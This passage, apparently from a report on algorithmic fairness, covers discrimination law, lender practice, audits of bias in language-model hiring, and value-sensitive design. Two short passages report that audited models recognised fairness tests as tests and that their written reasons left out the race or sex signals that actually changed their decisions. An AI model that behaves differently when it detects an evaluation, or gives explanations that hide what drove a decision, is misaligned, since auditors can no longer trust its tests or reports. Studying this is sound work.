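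Kim wrote before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard's and the University of North Carolina's use of race in admissions was unlawful. She cited earlier decisions that let universities treat race as one factor among many, but those decisions now have little force. The Court also reasoned that because places are limited, an advantage for some applicants is a disadvantage for others, which makes it harder to argue that a race-aware model merely changes people's odds.

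The ruling makes Kim's starting point more important, because a university that discriminates by race now has almost no way to justify it. It also casts doubt on her most ambitious claim, that a model may sometimes use race when it makes its predictions. She imagines a tool for predicting reoffending, where unstable housing is a much weaker predictor for Black defendants than for white ones. A tool with access to race could weigh housing differently for each group, and she argues that this would favour neither race consistently. A public body that used such a tool today would take a serious legal risk, even if the tool became more accurate for everyone.

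The decision concerned universities, which are subject to the Constitution or to conditions on federal money. It did not interpret Title VII or the credit laws, or decide whether an institution may choose neutral criteria to reduce a racial gap. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school that had done this, which left in place an appeals court's ruling for the school. But the attorney general's 2025 guidance treats some such choices as illegal. A developer who picks one of several equally accurate models because it has the smallest racial gap is on the safer side of Kim's line, but the Supreme Court has not ruled that this choice is legal.

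### How lenders search for a fairer model

American lenders have had to work with this uncertainty for decades. According to *The Fair Lending Model*, the interview study of the US financial industry, many respond to a disparity by looking for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap. Most still rely on dropping one variable at a time, but a few train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those whose performance is within 1 or 2 per cent of the best.

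To avoid accusations of using race, many lenders keep the people who build models apart from the people who test them. Only the testers can see customers' race and sex. At some firms the builders are not allowed to see the test results. One engineer said that builders were told to change the model but not what was wrong with it. Another left partly because the firm would not let builders work on fairness.

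The separation makes legal sense, because a developer who never sees race can hardly be accused of putting it into the model. But it makes the search inefficient, and some firms have relaxed it. One lets developers use a tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. The firm limits how often they can use it, because someone who tried 150 versions could infer a good deal about race from how the results changed. At other firms, developers first build the most accurate model they can, then begin a separate search for fairer ones.

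Engineers at a few firms had gone further and used demographic data to guide the search or to train models against a second program that looks for bias. One engineer said this was far more effective than dropping variables. Many other firms avoid such methods because regulators have never clearly approved them. According to the study, these firms overestimate the legal risk.

Firms also disagree about how much performance to give up, and some accept no loss. One consultant described modellers who would reject an alternative because it scored 0.49, rather than the original's 0.50, on a common measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers. The consultant added that firms may let a model get 2.5 or 5 per cent worse with age before they retrain it. If a loss is too small to matter for the bank's safety, it is hard to argue that avoiding it is a business necessity when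 the question is discrimination.

At several firms, business managers make the final decision. They can reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the risk of a penalty. Nachbar thinks that managers who make this financial calculation misunderstand legal rules. Some firms search for fairer models mainly to have something to show a regulator. Another firm often doesn't test models built from ordinary credit data, because its lawyers think it could defend them as common practice.

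Most participants said that regular inspections by regulators did more than lawsuits to make firms test their models. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review." The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised its rule removing disparate impact from its credit regulations. Courts have consistently read the underlying statute as covering disparate impact, so private lawsuits remain possible. But if the participants are right about what motivates lenders, many will now search less. The study did not include small lenders or state regulators, who may behave differently.

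### European rules on correction and on data

European discrimination law strictly limits the use of protected characteristics in decisions. In the UK, an employer that sets a lower cut-off for women discriminates against men, even if its motive is good. The law makes narrow exceptions for positive action, such as preferring a woman to an equally qualified man where women are under-represented. But Sargeant and Magnusson point out that the UK has no general ban on knowing or considering someone's protected characteristics, which allows testing a model with them and perhaps some uses in training. They also say that British courts and regulators have given no guidance on using these characteristics in automated decisions.

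A European company also may not be allowed to hold the data it needs to test a model for discrimination. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, religion or health. Sex and age are not on the list, so a bank can test for sex discrimination under the ordinary data protection rules, but testing for ethnic discrimination is much harder.

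The American practice of estimating race from surnames and addresses would not get around the European ban, according to Papageorgiou (2024) in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*. The GDPR covers data revealing ethnic origin, and the EU's highest court has read this to include data from which someone could infer that origin. A surname can therefore become sensitive data when a company uses it to guess ethnicity, and the guess is also sensitive data, even if it is wrong.

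The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception allowing providers of high-risk systems, which include most programs for hiring and credit scoring, to process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to widen the exception. According to National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities replied in January 2026 that the processing should still be allowed only where strictly necessary and that the law should clearly limit its scope.

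The final amendments are in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They took effect three days later, and the permission is now in a new Article 4a. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers of high-risk systems must still show that using sensitive data is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The firm adds that re-use of the sensitive data is restricted. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the political agreement behind the amendments extended the permission to systems that are not high-risk.

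The AI Act already allows a company to collect data on ethnicity to look for bias in a high-risk system, but the obligations for many such systems, including the duty to examine their data for bias, will not apply until 2027 or 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Article 4a is also an exception to data protection law, not to discrimination law. A bank could rely on it to compare refusal rates between ethnic groups, and perhaps to penalise the gap when training a model. It could not use the article to defend a different threshold for each group.

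### What correction costs in accuracy

A common objection to all these methods is that they make predictions worse. The objection has a mathematical basis, because once a developer has found the most accurate possible model, a further requirement cannot improve accuracy and may reduce it. But developers rarely find that model, and when several models are about equally accurate, the first reductions in a gap may be possible without losing accuracy. Lenders who train thousands of candidate models rely on this.

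Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that the loss from correcting a model is overstated, even when measured accuracy falls. They trained a standard model on the COMPAS data, then several versions with increasingly strict requirements for equal selection rates. In the strictest version, accuracy fell by about 31 per cent for Black defendants and 4.5 per cent for everyone else. The training data did not show who had reoffended, so accuracy here seems to mean agreement with COMPAS's own ratings, and less agreement is hardly a loss if those ratings are biased.

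The researchers then compared both versions with records of who reoffended within two years. (The paper uses the term "false positive" inconsistently, so the table follows its description of the results.)

| | Standard model | Strictest model |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high-risk, did not reoffend: Black | 63 | 2 |
| Rated high-risk, did not reoffend: others | 27 | 1 |
| Rated low-risk, reoffended: Black | 107 | 250 |
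| Rated low-risk, reoffended: others | 124 | 171 |
| Total errors | 321 | 424 |

The strictest model wrongly rated 87 fewer people as high-risk but missed 190 more who, according to the records, reoffended, because it gave far fewer high-risk ratings overall. A court could get a similar result by raising the threshold for all defendants, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of equal treatment from those of leniency. A fairer test would have kept the total number of high-risk ratings the same.

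Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the records show arrests, often for minor offences, rather than crimes, whereas judges mainly want to prevent violence. They are right that a model can predict arrests less well without making the public less safe, but this does not show that the correction did no harm to safety. The adjusted model would predict crime better only if it removed roughly as much bias as the arrest data had added. Equalising selection rates removes the entire gap between the groups, which is the right amount only if both pose the same risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, but they also accept that there is no reliable data on who commits crimes.

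They describe an earlier study of American mortgage applications that raises the same problem. A correction reduced the gap in approval rates between Black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by 6 per cent for others. Measured accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 points for Black applicants. But the model had learned from lenders' past decisions, so "accuracy" meant agreeing with those lenders. The figures do not show how many of the additional borrowers would have repaid, which a bank could learn only by lending to some of them.

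## How do these limits apply to language models, which have no fixed list of variables?

The methods described so far start from a table with a column for each variable. Some employers now instead use a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word in large amounts of text and then to follow instructions. The employer gives it a job description and a whole CV, and asks for a score, a ranking or a yes or no. The CV has no sex column to delete, but a first name usually indicates sex and often ethnicity, and a school, a language, a dialect or a gap in employment may carry some of the same information.

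The model also has no target variable in the earlier sense. A bank fits its model to records of who repaid, but an employer that uses a general-purpose language model has usually not fitted it to data about its own workers. The scores depend on patterns in the training text and on the developer's later training on fairness, and these may have opposite effects on a score. If the employer had to defend the scores as job related, it would need separate evidence that they predict good work.

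Nobody can look up how much weight a language model gives to sex, so researchers run experiments. They borrow the design from studies in which economists sent employers fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In one American study with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

### What the hiring audits found

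Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on the same 24,024 pairs of applicants for about 6,000 real American job adverts. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The models had to decide whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, though two of those results could be due to chance because so many models were tested.

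The table shows five of the models. A positive number means that the model accepted more White or more male applicants.

| Model | White minus Black (points) | Male minus female (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved the models closer to neutrality. That fits the OpenAI models, but the panel of models includes only one from 2023, which isn't enough to establish that models of that period generally favoured White men. A preference for Black or female applicants is no safer legally, because Title VII also protects White people and men.

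*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5. The study sent them 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, again changing only names. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 36 differences between groups was statistically significant. In hiring, candidates with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a difference close to zero. Being listed first among four candidates improved a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race or sex measured.

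The study also found that when four applications were identical except for names that signalled different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. A tie in such an audit is therefore weak evidence of how a model would treat real applicants, who are never identical. Vohra and Ravikiran drew their conclusions about ranking from applications that varied in quality, a task the models seldom described as a test. But names were the only signal of race or sex, and each field had only 12 basic profiles.

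The result can also depend on what the auditor asks for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short recommendation. Every model gave the male versions higher salary estimates on average, by between 1 and 2.8 per cent. The job lists tilted only slightly towards management for men. Part of the salary gap came from the wording, because the researchers had described men with words like "decisive" and women with words like "empathetic". When they used the same words for both, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

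Even the wording of a job advert can affect how a language model scores applicants. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six models gave women lower scores when the advert used assertive, stereotypically male language, and that more cooperative language partly reversed this. An employer that audits its model with one advert may get a different result with another.

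### Separating qualifications from proxies

These experiments hold qualifications constant, but real groups of applicants differ in education and experience. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) preserved those differences by generating 60,884 CVs for five occupations from American population statistics. Their causal analysis treated education and experience as a permitted route from sex or race to the score, and name and address as a forbidden one. They counted any effect they could not trace to either route as a direct effect.

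They ran 120 tests on seven small or older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. In 80 of these tests the CV had no photo and did not state the applicant's sex or race, yet 49 of them showed a direct effect. In six of the 120 tests, opposite effects cancelled out. For example, a model might directly take two points off women's scores while women's better education added two points, so an auditor who compared only average scores would find nothing wrong. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

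A model that reads only text can learn an applicant's sex only from the words, so even a "direct" effect of sex must come from something in the CV that the analysis did not fully capture. The researchers merged categories of variables that had many values, so some of the influence of particular names may have been counted as part of the direct effect. The count also does not measure the size of the effects, since with about 12,000 CVs per occupation, even a small effect could be statistically significant.

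### Redacting the CV

The obvious remedy is to remove names, pronouns and photos before the model reads anything. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using 18 models and CVs written for 100 real job descriptions in Singapore. The CVs had no names. The researchers added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, and changed nothing else.

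The models could still identify the groups. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. They inferred ethnicity from languages, and without that information one model's score fell from 0.97 to 0.13. They inferred gender from a combination of activities, volunteering and hobbies, much as several weak proxies in a lender's table can together reveal a borrower's group.

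When each CV competed against a version without the added details, the win rates of the most and least favoured groups also differed, by 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men generally did best, and Malay and Indian applicants did worst. Some of the added details, such as a robotics club, could be relevant to many jobs. In a further test on four models, however, the CVs differed only in the languages listed, and the Chinese-associated version still won most often, although none of the adverts required a particular language. The researchers chose deliberately stereotypical details, so ordinary CVs would probably reveal less.

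An employer could also delete languages and hobbies, but it would lose information that some jobs need, and it could hardly delete education. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous CVs, saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni network. Some CVs listed a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, which is also on Derek Mobley's CV. Others listed Georgetown or Emory, where most students are not Black. The models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges. Colleges differ in more than race, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal signals of race, which suggests race was at least part of the reason.

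### Telling the model not to discriminate

An employer can also leave the CV unchanged and instruct the model to assess candidates fairly. Earlier studies found that this worked, and Karvonen and Marks confirmed it under the same simple conditions. They tried four instructions, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, and the gaps between groups almost disappeared.

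The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. They kept the instructions against bias. With details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all began to recommend Black applicants for interview more often than White ones, by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black and female applicants. The gap remained even after the researchers removed the phrases praising diversity from Meta's description.

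Small changes to the task had effects that were hard to predict. The gap seen with Meta's details disappeared when the models had to reason step by step before answering, but it returned when the employer wanted only the top 10 per cent of candidates. An employer that tested only one form of its prompt would not know how the models would respond to another.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a later study, supports the main finding. It tested five models with Japanese CVs, company descriptions and prompts, and found that the models favoured women even when explicitly instructed to be fair. Vohra and Ravikiran got reassuring results for newer models, but they used minimal prompts without details about a company. Karvonen and Marks also found little bias under those conditions, so the results don't contradict the 2026 study. It is still unknown whether the newest models stay fair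 with realistic prompts.

### Editing the model's internal representations

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy works inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A characteristic such as sex often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space, so the activations for texts about men lie further along it than those for texts about women.

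The method has three steps:

1. Feed the model many short texts that differ in the race or sex of the person described, and average the activations for each group.
2. Take the direction from one average to the other (after some rescaling), and find the midpoint between the groups along it.
3. Whenever the model reads a CV, move each activation to that midpoint along this direction, and leave it unchanged in every other direction.

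If **v** is an activation, **u** the direction (with length 1) and *b* the position of the midpoint, the new activation is

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

Suppose that texts about men average 3 along the direction and texts about women average 1. The midpoint is 2. Activations at 2.7 and 1.2 both move to 2, so this direction no longer distinguishes the two applicants.

The researchers tried this on four models whose internals are public. The gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every setting and usually below 1. They fell even in the test where colleges signalled race, although the direction came from texts that signalled it in other ways. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 for two Gemma 3 models.

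This is the best-supported of the three remedies, but the evidence comes from one study of two characteristics, each with only two groups. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot edit its activations, so the developer would have to do it. The edit may also leave information behind. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) applied a related method to programs that analyse chest X-rays. Afterwards, a more flexible program could still identify the patients' sex almost perfectly from one of the edited representations. A hiring model would not necessarily use the remaining information, so the employer still has to test the model's decisions to find out whether it does.

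Legally, the edit resembles using a protected characteristic in training, because developers need example texts labelled by race and sex but do not need to know an applicant's group.

### When ignoring a difference is the mistake

A model that ignored sex and religion everywhere would give wrong answers about the law. The American military draft has applied only to men. A shop that bans all headwear can forbid an employee to wear a baseball cap, but it may have to make an exception for a hijab. A synagogue may limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, although most employers may not choose staff by religion.

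In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues call the ability to recognise such cases *difference awareness*. They reviewed 37 existing fairness tests for language models and found that a model could pass 32 of them by treating all groups the same. They then wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half.

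Two scores summarise the results. Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half for which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness measures whether the model draws distinctions only where it should. If a model correctly picks a group in 600 of the first 1,000 questions, its difference awareness is 0.6. If it also wrongly picks a group in 200 of the second 1,000, its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200) = 0.75.

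Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but not better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but answer incorrectly when instructed to be fair. Instructions of this kind, which fail to prevent discrimination in realistic hiring, can therefore cause errors in other tasks.

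Four of the eight question sets are about facts and law, and the other four involve value judgements. One of the value sets is about whether more effort should be made to recruit people from a particular group into an occupation, and "Black Americans" is scored as correct where they are underrepresented. Many people would disagree, and after *Students for Fair Admissions* an American employer that acted on this answer by preferring Black applicants would take a serious legal risk. A low score on that set may therefore reflect a different view of fairness rather than ignorance. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise against averaging the eight scores.

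Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before answering the question. This method gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 comparisons. But they tested it only on questions about values, so the result does not show that it would improve legal answers. Models sometimes made their mistake in the first step, and giving them the correct answer to that step did not always improve the second.

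The scores vary widely with the prompt. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on the recruitment questions with 22 combinations of prompts, and the model's difference awareness score ranged from 0.02 to 0.83.

Wang and colleagues' questions don't cover medicine, but the same two errors occur there. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes earlier studies of both. One tested four commercial models, and all of them repeated discredited claims about race and the body. In another, GPT-4 did not accurately reflect how common various conditions are in different groups. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) suggests hiding race and sex from a model that decides how urgently emergency patients need care, but not from one that helps with diagnosis, because some conditions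 produce different symptoms in men and women.

Models are not consistent about when sex matters. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025) asked models whether a patient's gender was relevant to a case, and told them to answer as a man, as a woman or with no stated gender. For neurology cases, Llama 3.1 8B answered that the patient's gender was relevant 33 per cent of the time when told to answer as a man, never when told to answer as a woman, and 50 per cent of the time with no stated gender. GPT-4.1's figure was 17 per cent in all three roles.

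Newer models can still react to such labels when judging an image. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* added a race or sex label to requests about 705 dental X-rays. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all changed some recommendations, though the largest average shift was less than 6 per cent of the distance between two answer categories.

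### What a model's stated reasons show

Unlike a lender's scoring formula, a language model can write a paragraph explaining its decision. This explanation would be useful to a manager or a court if it showed whether race or sex played a part.

Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations from models that demonstrably favoured one group, and had another model search them too, but found no mention of race or gender. They then looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the signal of race or sex changed. Its written reasoning mentioned neither race nor sex in any of these cases. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) also found that a model's explanation may not reveal that it relied on a patient's race.

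So an explanation that doesn't mention sex is not evidence that sex played no part. But a reader can still compare it with the CV and catch a false statement, such as a claim that the applicant lacks a qualification she has. An explanation can also reveal stereotypes that the decision does not. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a medical model may give the same answer for two patients but add assumptions about one patient's lifestyle or tolerance of pain, which could influence a doctor who reads them. In Keita and colleagues' study, the recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for competence and drive, although this mostly reflected the wording the researchers had put into the CVs.

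Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision, but does not reliably improve it. The triage study found much less bias when models reasoned first. In the Singapore study, asking for a short explanation slightly increased the average gap between groups, though some models improved and others got worse.

A better way to investigate a particular decision is to change the suspect detail and run the model again. Barach (2026) gives a procedure for this in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*. For each applicant, the auditor replaces the protected characteristics and their known proxies with the values of the favoured group, calculates a new score, and flags the case if the decision changes. Barach tested the procedure on simple statistical models, not language models. On census data, with high income standing in for getting the job, 8 per cent of decisions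 changed. When reviewers started with the largest changes in score, the first 5 per cent of cases included 55 per cent of the people whom the model had wrongly rejected by this test.

Barach's worked example also shows that an explanation from outside the model can be incomplete. One applicant's score rose 38 points, from 28 to 66, when the protected characteristics changed. The accompanying explanation, which came from a simplified copy of the model, attributed about 10 of those points to her sex, 7 to her age and 5 to her race, or about 22 in total.

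With a language model, the auditor has to rewrite the CV, and must decide whether to change only the name or also the college, the hobbies and the career break. If the decision changes once, the cause may be something other than race or sex. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names overall, but in 443 pairs it accepted only the Black applicant, perhaps because particular names affected its decisions. To investigate one rejection, an auditor should therefore try many names from each group and repeat each request. If the model usually accepts the CV with a man's name and usually rejects it with a woman's, the applicant has good evidence that sex affected the decision, whatever explanation the model generated.

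## How does value-sensitive design turn a legal or ethical limit into design requirements?

Most of the corrections described so far start only after somebody has chosen what a model will predict and from which data. The makers of the hospital program that ranked patients by cost made their main mistake when making that choice. In value-sensitive design, the makers of a system ask whom it will affect and what matters to those people before they settle on a design.

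The method comes from the computer scientist Batya Friedman, who also worked with Helen Nissenbaum on the sources of bias in computer systems. *Value Sensitive Design* (Friedman and Hendry, 2019) traces its roots to a 1992 paper by Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computing. Friedman first used the name in an article in the mid-1990s. In 1999 Friedman, Kahn and the computer scientist Alan Borning set up a laboratory for the method at the University of Washington.

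The main claim of value-sensitive design is that a technology suits some values better than others. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, give the example of a screwdriver, which turns screws well and can also dig up weeds, but makes a poor ladle. An online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps colleagues hold each other to account but makes privacy difficult. People still decide how to use the calendar, but a designer who ignores privacy until the end may find that the whole structure makes it hard to protect.

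The method also distinguishes moral values from ease of use. Friedman and colleagues borrow an example from the usability expert Jakob Nielsen of a computer system that checks applicants for unemployment benefits by asking many personal questions and looking for inconsistent answers. The system could be very easy to use and still be an unacceptable invasion of privacy.

### Three kinds of investigation

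Designers who follow the method carry out three kinds of investigation, usually several times each:

- A *conceptual* investigation identifies the people a system will affect and the values at stake. It produces a list of stakeholders and working definitions of the values.
- An *empirical* investigation studies those people, through interviews, surveys or experiments. It produces evidence about what they want, how they rank competing values, and whether they act as they say they do.
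- A *technical* investigation studies the technology. It produces either an assessment of how an existing design helps or hinders a value, or a new design that supports it better.

An early project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows how the three fit together. Friedman's team first set out five conditions for informed consent to a cookie: the browser discloses the likely benefits and harms, and the user understands them, is not coerced, is competent to decide, and has a clear chance to accept or refuse. The team then checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these conditions. By 1999 both browsers gave users more control than in 1995, but they still accepted all cookies by default and gave no information about possible harms.

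Next, the team redesigned a browser so that a sidebar listed each cookie as it arrived, with third-party cookies in red. Trials during this work revealed a problem that the original definition did not cover. If a browser asks for consent too often, people stop reading and click whatever dismisses the request. The team therefore added a sixth condition, minimal distraction.

### People who never use the system

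*Direct stakeholders* use a system or its output. *Indirect stakeholders* are the other people it affects, and designers often forget them. According to Friedman and colleagues, designers of medical records systems tended to think of insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses, and paid too little attention to patients' privacy.

In another project, researchers studied whether a large screen with a live view of a nearby plaza could benefit office workers as much as a real window. The camera also filmed passersby without their knowledge. The researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the pictures would go to one viewer or to millions. A study of the office workers alone could have shown that the screen was pleasant to look at, but it would not have revealed these concerns.

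Almost anyone might count as an indirect stakeholder of a large system. Friedman and colleagues suggest giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat.

Different stakeholders often want conflicting things, and one person's values can also conflict. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, call these conflicts value tensions and describe a technique for reducing them, *value dams and flows*. Designers first discard any feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (a dam). They then favour the remaining features that many stakeholders like (a flow).

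The survey also advises designers to distinguish their own values from those of stakeholders and those the project is committed to. The team behind UrbanSim, a program that predicts how cities will grow, leaned towards protecting the environment. But the project was committed to treating competing views even-handedly, including those of people who wanted economic development, so the team scheduled regular reviews to check for bias.

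### From a value to a measurement

"Non-discrimination" is too vague for an engineer to build or test. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the *value hierarchy* to make such values precise. It has values at the top, then norms that state what respecting a value involves in a particular setting, and finally design requirements that somebody can check.

The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) reports the example of a cage for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm is that a hen should have enough living space. The requirements for meeting that norm are at least 450 square centimetres of floor for each hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area.

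The steps between levels are not logical deductions. Someone could care about animal welfare and agree that hens need enough space, but think the figure of 450 square centimetres, which is less than a sheet of A4 paper, is absurd. A chart that shows the steps helps people see where they disagree. They may understand a shared value differently, or agree on a norm but dispute the number.

How designers understand a value can change the whole product. In *Design for values*, van de Poel (2024) gives the example of privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it soon. If privacy means control, the app has to let users choose who sees which data and keep track of their choices. If privacy means that information goes only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, the designers must first find out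 what people expect.

Designers can also read the hierarchy upwards, starting from an existing requirement and asking what purpose it serves. Suppose our bank has an old rule against lending to anyone who has been in their job for less than a year. The lending department might explain that the rule ensures that borrowers have a steady income, which protects both the bank and its customers from loans that go bad. Once the bank knows the purpose, it can look for a requirement that serves it better, such as a check on whether an applicant's income has been steady across several jobs. If the only purpose anyone can name is that the rule improves predictions, then the rule is a product of neutral analysis, and the bank still has to justify it.

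### Limits that stakeholders cannot vote away

A method that asks people what they value may get answers that no decent system should follow. Van de Poel observes that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, but that this does not make discrimination morally valuable. Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* similarly argues that slavery does not become acceptable just because a group believes in it. The method therefore needs some values that hold whatever the stakeholders say.

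Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020), in *Designing for human rights in AI*, take their values from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They place human dignity at the top, followed by freedom, equality, solidarity and the right to life. More familiar aims, such as non-discrimination, privacy, transparency and safety, come below these. Stakeholders do not choose these values but help work out what the values require in a given setting, through the same three kinds of investigation.

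The pension dispute in *Manhart* shows why some limits need this protection. Men far outnumbered women in the fund, so if the employer had asked its workers whether women should contribute more, most would have gained from answering yes. Value dams might have blocked the charge, since many women would have objected strongly, but men could have objected just as strongly to sharing the cost. Consultation could not have settled the matter, but Title VII already prohibited charging women more.

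Aizenberg and van den Hoven treat human rights as moral values and set aside how courts interpret them. This lets stakeholders ask for more than the law requires, but a bank could follow the whole process sincerely and still break the law because its stakeholders had misunderstood a rule. The bank also can't simply copy the Charter into a list of forbidden variables. The Charter's article on non-discrimination includes "property" among its grounds, but a lender needs to consider what applicants own and earn to judge whether they can repay.

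It therefore helps to sort a bank's limits before consulting anybody. In an EU country, the law fixes some of them completely, such as the bans on using ethnicity and sex. It sets others but leaves the details open, such as the rule against unjustified disadvantage to an ethnic group. Stakeholders can suggest less harmful alternatives, but a court ultimately decides what is justified. Consultation cannot remove any limit that the law imposes, but the bank and its stakeholders can decide the rest, such as whether to use lawful but intrusive data. If some applicants strongly object to the use of location records from their phones, the bank can treat their objection as a value dam and leave the records out, even though the law allows them.

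### Designing the lender's model

Suppose our bank operates in an EU country and has not yet built its model. For simplicity, the example covers only ethnicity and two groups, a majority and a minority. All figures are invented.

The direct stakeholders are the loan officers who will see the scores and the managers who will rely on them. The indirect stakeholders are mainly the applicants, but also include their families and people who never apply because they expect a refusal. The bank has no files on that last group, so it has to look for them elsewhere, for example through debt advisers and community organisations.

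The conceptual investigation divides non-discrimination into two norms, one for each legal form of discrimination. The program must not use ethnicity, and it must not produce an unjustified gap in refusals between groups. In interviews, applicants say they also want to know why the bank refused them and to be able to challenge mistakes. Aizenberg and van den Hoven regard both as part of individual freedom, because people who cannot contest a score have to accept the program's assessment of them. They want decisions to come with justifications that the affected people can understand, and they want those people to help define what counts as such a justification.

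The bank's designers then turn each norm into something that can fail a test:

| Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No use of ethnicity | Neither the model nor the loan officers receive an applicant's ethnicity, or a close substitute such as mother tongue | Inspect the data that reach the model and the officers' screens |
| No unjustified gap in refusals | Every variable must help to predict default within each group, and no similarly accurate lawful model may have a smaller gap | A separate team compares refusal rates and alternative models |
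| The same standard for everyone | All applicants face one cut-off, and an officer reviews any score within two points of it | Check a random sample of decisions |
| Understandable refusals | The letter names the facts that lowered the score most | At least nine in ten volunteers can explain a sample letter correctly |
| A real chance to object | Applicants can add evidence, and someone with the power to reverse the decision replies within 14 days | Count late replies and compare reversals between the groups |

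IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a practical guide to the hierarchy, notes that a norm can be a command or a prohibition. Here the prohibition on using ethnicity is the easiest to turn into a requirement, while the word "unjustified" is much harder. The table replaces that word with two checks that a court would probably find relevant, but a court could still rule against a model that passes both.

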